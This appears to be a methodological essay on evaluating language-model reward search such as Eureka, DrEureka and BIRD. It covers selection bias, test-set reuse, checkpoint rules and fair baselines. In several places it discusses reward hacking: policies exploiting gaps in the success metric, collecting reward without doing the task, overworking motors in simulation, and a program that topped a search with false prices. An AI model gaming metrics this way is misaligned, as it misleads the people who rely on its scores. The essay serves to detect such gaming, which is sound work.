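
### What the 83% counts

The 83% corresponds to 24 tasks, all nine in one benchmark and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks in the other. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as matching or beating the human-written reward on these 24, so the figure apparently counts ties as wins.

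The 52% comes from a normalized score:

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

"Sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on F. A reward that does as well as the human-written one scores 1, provided the human-written one beats sparse. If the human and sparse scores are close, a small gain becomes a huge ratio, so Ma and colleagues limit each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, an average improvement of 55% could come from eight tasks scoring 3 while the other 21 only match the human-written reward.

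Both figures are based on F, so a policy that exploited a gap in F would count as a success. F also seems to contradict the task description in at least one case, unless the paper's appendix has a misprint. The appendix describes two tasks in which the hands must close an open door, but F counts a success when the door-handle distance is below 0.5 in one task and above 0.5 in the other. Retraining wouldn't reveal such an error in F.

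### Retraining, restarts and checkpoints

For the published result, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged their scores, which removes most of the winner's curse. In the earlier invented example, the winning reward scored 0.74 in the search, but its true average was 0.55. Five new runs would average about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.045.

Ma and colleagues describe the five runs as independent. If one of them had reused the seed on which the reward won, and training were exactly repeatable, the five-run average would include a fifth of the winning score's lucky gain, or about 0.04.

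The restarts are a bigger concern because, outside one ablation, the published figures use the best of Eureka's five searches per task. Whether this adds bias depends on when the best search was chosen, and the paper's description fits either order. If Ma and colleagues chose the best search by its original score and then retrained its reward, the new average does not have this bias. If they retrained all five winners and reported the highest average, they also used the retraining runs for selection. In the example, with five equally good winners, the highest average would be too high by about 1.16 × 0.045 = 0.05. The human-written reward doesn't get this boost, since there is only one per task.

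Even an unbiased estimate of the maximum score is for the best of 400 candidates, so someone who runs a single search should expect a lower score. For example, Cardenoso and Caarls ran smaller Eureka searches, and on four tasks their ten winners did worse on average than the shipped rewards, though their set-up also differed in other ways.

Finally, each retrained policy's score is its highest F across ten checkpoints. The same rule applies to every method, but it favours rewards with less stable training. If scores fluctuate independently between checkpoints, taking the best of ten adds about 0.03 when the standard deviation is 0.02 and about 0.08 when it is 0.05. Ma and colleagues note that training was less smooth on Eureka's rewards than on the human-written ones in the two-handed tasks, so the rule may slightly favour Eureka.

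They also give 95% confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks, based on 100 runs per method (five for each of 20 tasks). These intervals reflect luck in training a policy on a fixed reward, but not luck in the search, which might have found a better or worse reward if run again.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Eureka tried up to 400 reward functions per task and received F for each one it used in training. The human-written rewards came with the benchmarks. Their designers may have tried far fewer versions and may have had goals other than maximizing F.

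The training settings bias the comparison in the other direction, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned them to work well with the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues used them unchanged for Eureka and suggest that this is why its training was less smooth. Nobody has measured either bias, so it is unclear whether they cancel.

One of Eureka's experiments suggests that search effort matters a great deal. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues started the search from the human-written reward instead of from scratch. The resulting rewards beat both the human-written reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, so the human-written reward had left considerable room for improvement through search. A fairer comparison would also search for improvements to the human-written reward, for example by using 400 training runs to tune its weights, and would tune the training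 settings separately for each reward.

With a known success metric and hundreds of training runs, Eureka usually found a reward that scored at least as well on that metric as the reward shipped with the benchmark. This supports a narrower claim than "better than human experts", but it is still useful to an engineer who has a simulator and would otherwise use the shipped reward.

### A test protocol

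The protocol below assumes five searches of 80 candidates, or 400 training runs in all. The amounts are suggestions and should change with the noise in training.

1. **Write the plan first.** It should name F, a second metric, the reward to compare against, the checkpoint rule and the smallest improvement that would matter.
2. **Divide the seeds and environments into three groups.** Seeds 0 to 999 could be for the search, 1000 to 1999 for choosing between finalists and 2000 upwards for the final test. With 300 room layouts, the split might be 200, 50 and 50.
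3. **Run the searches.** Save every candidate's code and score, including those that crashed.
4. **Choose a finalist.** Retrain the five winners on three seeds each from the second group, and keep the reward with the best average. This takes 15 runs.
5. **Fix everything.** From here on, nobody changes the reward, the training settings or the checkpoint rule.
6. **Run the final test.** Train on the finalist and the comparison reward with 16 seeds each from the third group, and run every policy in the 50 unseen layouts. This takes 32 runs.
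7. **Report the result, whatever it is.** Include every run, the difference with its confidence interval, and the second metric.

The extra training takes 47 runs, about 12% as many as the searches used. Sixteen seeds per reward are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 if the standard deviation across single runs is 0.10, as in the example. The table gives the number of seeds per reward needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level.

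| True difference in score | Training runs per reward |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63 |
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 7 |
| 0.20 | 4 |

These are normal approximations, so the smallest numbers are slightly too low. At the same noise level, the five runs that Ma and colleagues used would reliably detect only differences of about 0.18 or more on a single task.

The second metric should measure something the designer cares about that F does not, such as peak contact force or energy used per metre. The designer has to keep it out of the model's feedback and not use it to choose between finalists. If F rises and the second metric gets worse, the designer should state this in the final report, even if the winner passes on F.

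A team that only wants to deploy one trained network can skip most of the retraining and test that network in the unseen layouts.

### Choosing the checkpoint without F

The simplest checkpoint rule is to take each policy at the end of training, but policies sometimes get worse toward the end. ERA-U instead takes each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward, which also avoids using F. BIRD checks up to 20 evenly spaced points in training to find where this reward was highest.

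This rule gave the clearest improvement in benchmark score of the 30 design choices that BIRD's developers tested. They also tested using the highest F during training, which had no clear benefit. So there is little reason to choose the checkpoint by F, at least on the nine tasks in that experiment.

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest own reward also helps a test expose a reward function that can be exploited. If a policy first learns the task and later learns to collect reward without doing it, this rule will probably pick a checkpoint from the later stage. That checkpoint will score badly on F, which correctly reflects the result of training on that reward function. Selecting by the best F would pick the earlier checkpoint and hide the problem.

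The comparison reward needs the same treatment, with its policies taken at their own peak under that reward. The rule has no effect if the training software evaluates the policy only once, as it did for BIRD's patient-care tasks, where all of training ran as a single compiled program.

### How repeated looks wear out a test

A held-out test stops being held out once its results influence the next revision. Suppose a team runs the final test, finds that the robot fails in narrow corridors, adds a reward term for corridors and tests again in the same 50 layouts. The second score partly reflects how well the team adapted the reward to those layouts.

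Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions over and over and see their score on a public leaderboard. If someone fixes k submissions in advance and tests them on n independent examples, a standard bound gives the probability that any score is off by more than ε:

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, testing 100 submissions instead of one raises the possible error only from 0.043 to 0.064, provided nobody chose the submissions by looking at earlier scores.

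The bound fails when each submission depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show that the error of an ordinary leaderboard can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 submissions could produce ten times the error of one. Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes less information. It publishes a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if that score beats the best so far by more than the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

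With a step of 0.05 and scores between 0 and 1, the published best can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions a team makes, so the team can't build on tiny accidental gains. For k submissions, the worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises that bound by about a quarter, while √k rises tenfold.

These are worst cases, and overfitting in ordinary use can be much milder. Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions to a real competition and found that there had been little overfitting and that the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from the original one.

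*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another way to ration information, an algorithm called Thresholdout. In a reward search, it would compare a policy's success rate in the search's layouts with its success rate in the held-out ones. If the two rates are close, the team gets only the first, which it already knew. If not, the team gets the held-out rate with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this approach can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size, and proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers.

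None of these methods suits a test with 16 training seeds, because their guarantees need many independent test cases. With a simulator, it is easier to generate new seeds, and often new layouts, each time the test is used. Limiting how often a test is used is more useful for tests that are hard to replace, such as trials on a real robot or a set of scenes that experts built by hand.

Even with new seeds, if a team tests five equally good revisions on 16 seeds each and reports the best average, that average will be about 0.03 too high. The published number should come from another group of seeds that the team uses only after it has stopped revising.

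### From the simulator to a real robot

The most demanding test is one that the search could not have run. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used simulator scores to select rewards, then tested the resulting policies on physical robots. The physical results were the ones that mattered, because the search did not have exact values for real-world friction, masses and motor behaviour.

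They expected the search to favour reward functions without safety terms such as a torque penalty, because a policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. They put the safety instruction in the prompt, instead of adding penalties after the search, so that the language model could balance the safety terms against the rest of the reward.

After the search, the system varies one physical property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the winning policy still works. The language model uses these ranges to propose several sets of randomized physics, and a new policy trains under each. These policies are hard to rank in simulation because each trained under different conditions. Ma and colleagues kept them all and reported both the best and the average result on the real robot. The average is more trustworthy, because the best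 policy was chosen using the same test results that were reported for it.

On a four-legged robot, the policies ran 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than policies trained with a human-designed reward and randomization. With a robot hand, the best policy turned a cube nearly four times as often as the human-designed one in the same time. Both comparisons change the reward and the randomization together, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone. They are still good evidence that an automated search can produce something useful outside its simulator.

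Ma and colleagues concluded from their ablations that every component of the system, including the safety instruction, was essential for producing effective rewards with safety terms. The most informative test of such an instruction is to run the search with and without it and compare the two winning rewards in simulation and on the robot. If one winner scores higher than the other in simulation but lower on the robot, it has probably exploited an error in the simulator.

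### A reward rule tested on other games

Most generated rewards don't transfer to other tasks, because their code refers to particular objects or joints. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) searched for a more general reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell a policy's behaviour from an expert's. A formula then converts the discriminator's output x into the policy's reward. People had designed the existing formulas, so the researchers had a language model evolve a new one.

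The search tried 200 formulas on a simplified version of Space Invaders, ranking them by how closely the trained policy's behaviour matched the expert's. The winner was

0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

This curve rises from 0 to 1. On the game used for the search, it reduced the distance from the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the human-designed formulas.

The results from other settings are more important. On two other games, Asterix and Breakout, the new formula beat all four human-designed ones. On five simulated robots, it had the best average score but a slightly lower median than one of the alternatives. It also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with a different learning algorithm.

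The results were less favourable to the new formula when the discriminator's training was changed. Chirra and colleagues report that the formula beat GAIL under three of five regularization methods, which restrain the discriminator. Their averages include Space Invaders, the game used to select the formula. The table excludes that game and averages the scores for Asterix and Breakout, on a scale where 1 is the expert's level.

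| Regularization | New formula | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Weight decay | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The count is still three out of five, but the advantage with weight decay falls from 0.20 to 0.06. So the formula works on other games, but whether it beats GAIL depends on a setting that stayed fixed throughout the search.

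They also repeated the search itself. A second run on Space Invaders found formulas with much the same shape, and a run on Breakout found the original winner again among its top five. These repeats show that the first search result was not just luck, which retraining can't show. However, the formula has only one input, so it had little room to fit the details of a particular game. A robot reward with a dozen terms has much more room to fit the details of its task.

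### Looking for environments that break the reward

Randomly chosen test layouts give a fair estimate of how often a policy fails, but they may miss rare failures. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that looks for revealing environments while a person is still designing the reward.

The method treats the designer's current reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming only that this reward works well in the environments tried so far. Many different rewards would fit that evidence, so the method estimates how much the designer's response to each candidate environment would narrow down the possibilities. It then shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward.

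He and Dragan tested their method on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. They compared it with picking environments at random and with picking the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than either alternative. They then recruited 14 robotics experts to design rewards. The experts' rewards also caused the fewest violations in held-out environments when the method had picked the environments they designed for. Violations included collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

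Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On a nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward made the car crash, but a heuristic based on crowding would have ranked that road low. Other environments led to near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them.

The method would be hard to use inside a Eureka-style loop because it has to work out the best behaviour for many possible rewards in many environments. This was feasible for a simple car with known dynamics, but a typical robot policy would need a training run each time.

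A more practical version needs no new training. After each round, the search could run the winner and the runner-up in a few thousand generated layouts and show someone the ones where the two policies behave most differently. Any layout that leads to a revision becomes part of the search data, so the final test should use different layouts. The failure rate in normal use should be estimated from a representative sample, not from deliberately difficult layouts.

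### Selection among search methods

Researchers developing a reward search also try many versions and keep the one that scores best. BIRD's developers are unusually open about this. They stopped tuning ERA-U at the 24th configuration, which scored 0.21 higher than RDA on the four development tasks. Each comparison usually used three to seven searches per task.

That lead has a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32, which isn't adjusted for the other 23 attempts. If all 24 configurations had been equal to RDA, with a standard error of about 0.06 each, the best result would still have appeared about 0.12 better by luck. The actual lead is well above that, but some of it is probably luck.

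The log of the 24 attempts also shows how unstable such comparisons can be. One configuration led RDA by 0.13, but removing the pre-training check that had never rejected a candidate reduced the lead to 0.01. The check had also given the model information from expert demonstrations, so the drop may be due to losing that information or to noise.

The developers then re-ranked the methods, first without the four development tasks and then without all seven tasks they list as used during development. ERA-U and ERA-S kept the top two places both times. This is the right kind of check, and few papers on reward search include one.

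The second ranking could be stricter, though. It still includes four tasks from the experiment on 30 design choices, which led the developers towards simple recipes like ERA-U. If those count as development tasks too, ten of the 21 tasks remain. Every method gets a perfect score on one of these ten, and the checkpoint rule has no effect on four others. ERA-S is the cleaner result in this respect, because the developers did no further tuning for it.

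### What the same budget would buy

A winning reward should also beat the best reward found with the same resources but without the method's special features. For an iterative search, the obvious baseline is to write all the reward functions at the start, train on each and keep the best.

In program search, the result of this comparison depends on whether researchers match the number of programs or the number of tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. IBM's audit found that generating one revised program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contained earlier programs, while an independent attempt took 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolutionary search about six times as many tokens.

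When Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token cost and removed the exploits, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. The other three involved placing points in a triangle, where its advantage was 23% to 28%. Evolution's advantage was larger when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, including 53% to 59% on the cloud task. The comparison stopped while the evolutionary searches were still improving and independent sampling had nearly levelled off, so larger budgets might favour evolution.

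The cost of reward search also includes a training run for each candidate. BIRD's totals work out to an average of about 37,000 tokens per trained policy. Training a policy took roughly eight minutes on eight processor cores for Meta-World, but about 35 minutes on a high-end GPU for HumanoidBench. For HumanoidBench, the number of training runs is a reasonable measure of cost. For Meta-World, the language model may cost more than the training, so a paper should report both token use and the number of training runs.

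BIRD compared searches by number of training runs and found that iteration had no advantage over a single round once each search had used all 80 candidates. A new method should therefore have to beat a single round of 80 candidates, with the winning reward from each retrained on new random seeds.

The number of searches also matters. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three program-search methods using the result of one search and the best result from 40. The table shows their scores on the cloud task, multiplied by 1,000.

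| Method | One search | Best of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX moves from last place to first. An exploit may have contributed, since IBM's audit found that a program with false prices had topped EvoX's results on this task. But the leader also changed on the triangle task, whose scorer checks its own output, though EvoX's final lead there was under 1%.

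Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for every combination of number of searches and number of iterations, which requires no new runs if the logs are complete. A reward-search paper can do a small version of this with five restarts. Suppose the five winners score 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 after retraining. Averaging the best score over all subsets of each size gives an expected score of 0.57 for one search, 0.62 for the best of two and 0.66 for the best of three. A reader with enough compute for one search can plan on 0.57 instead of the 0.70 they might expect if the paper reported only the maximum.
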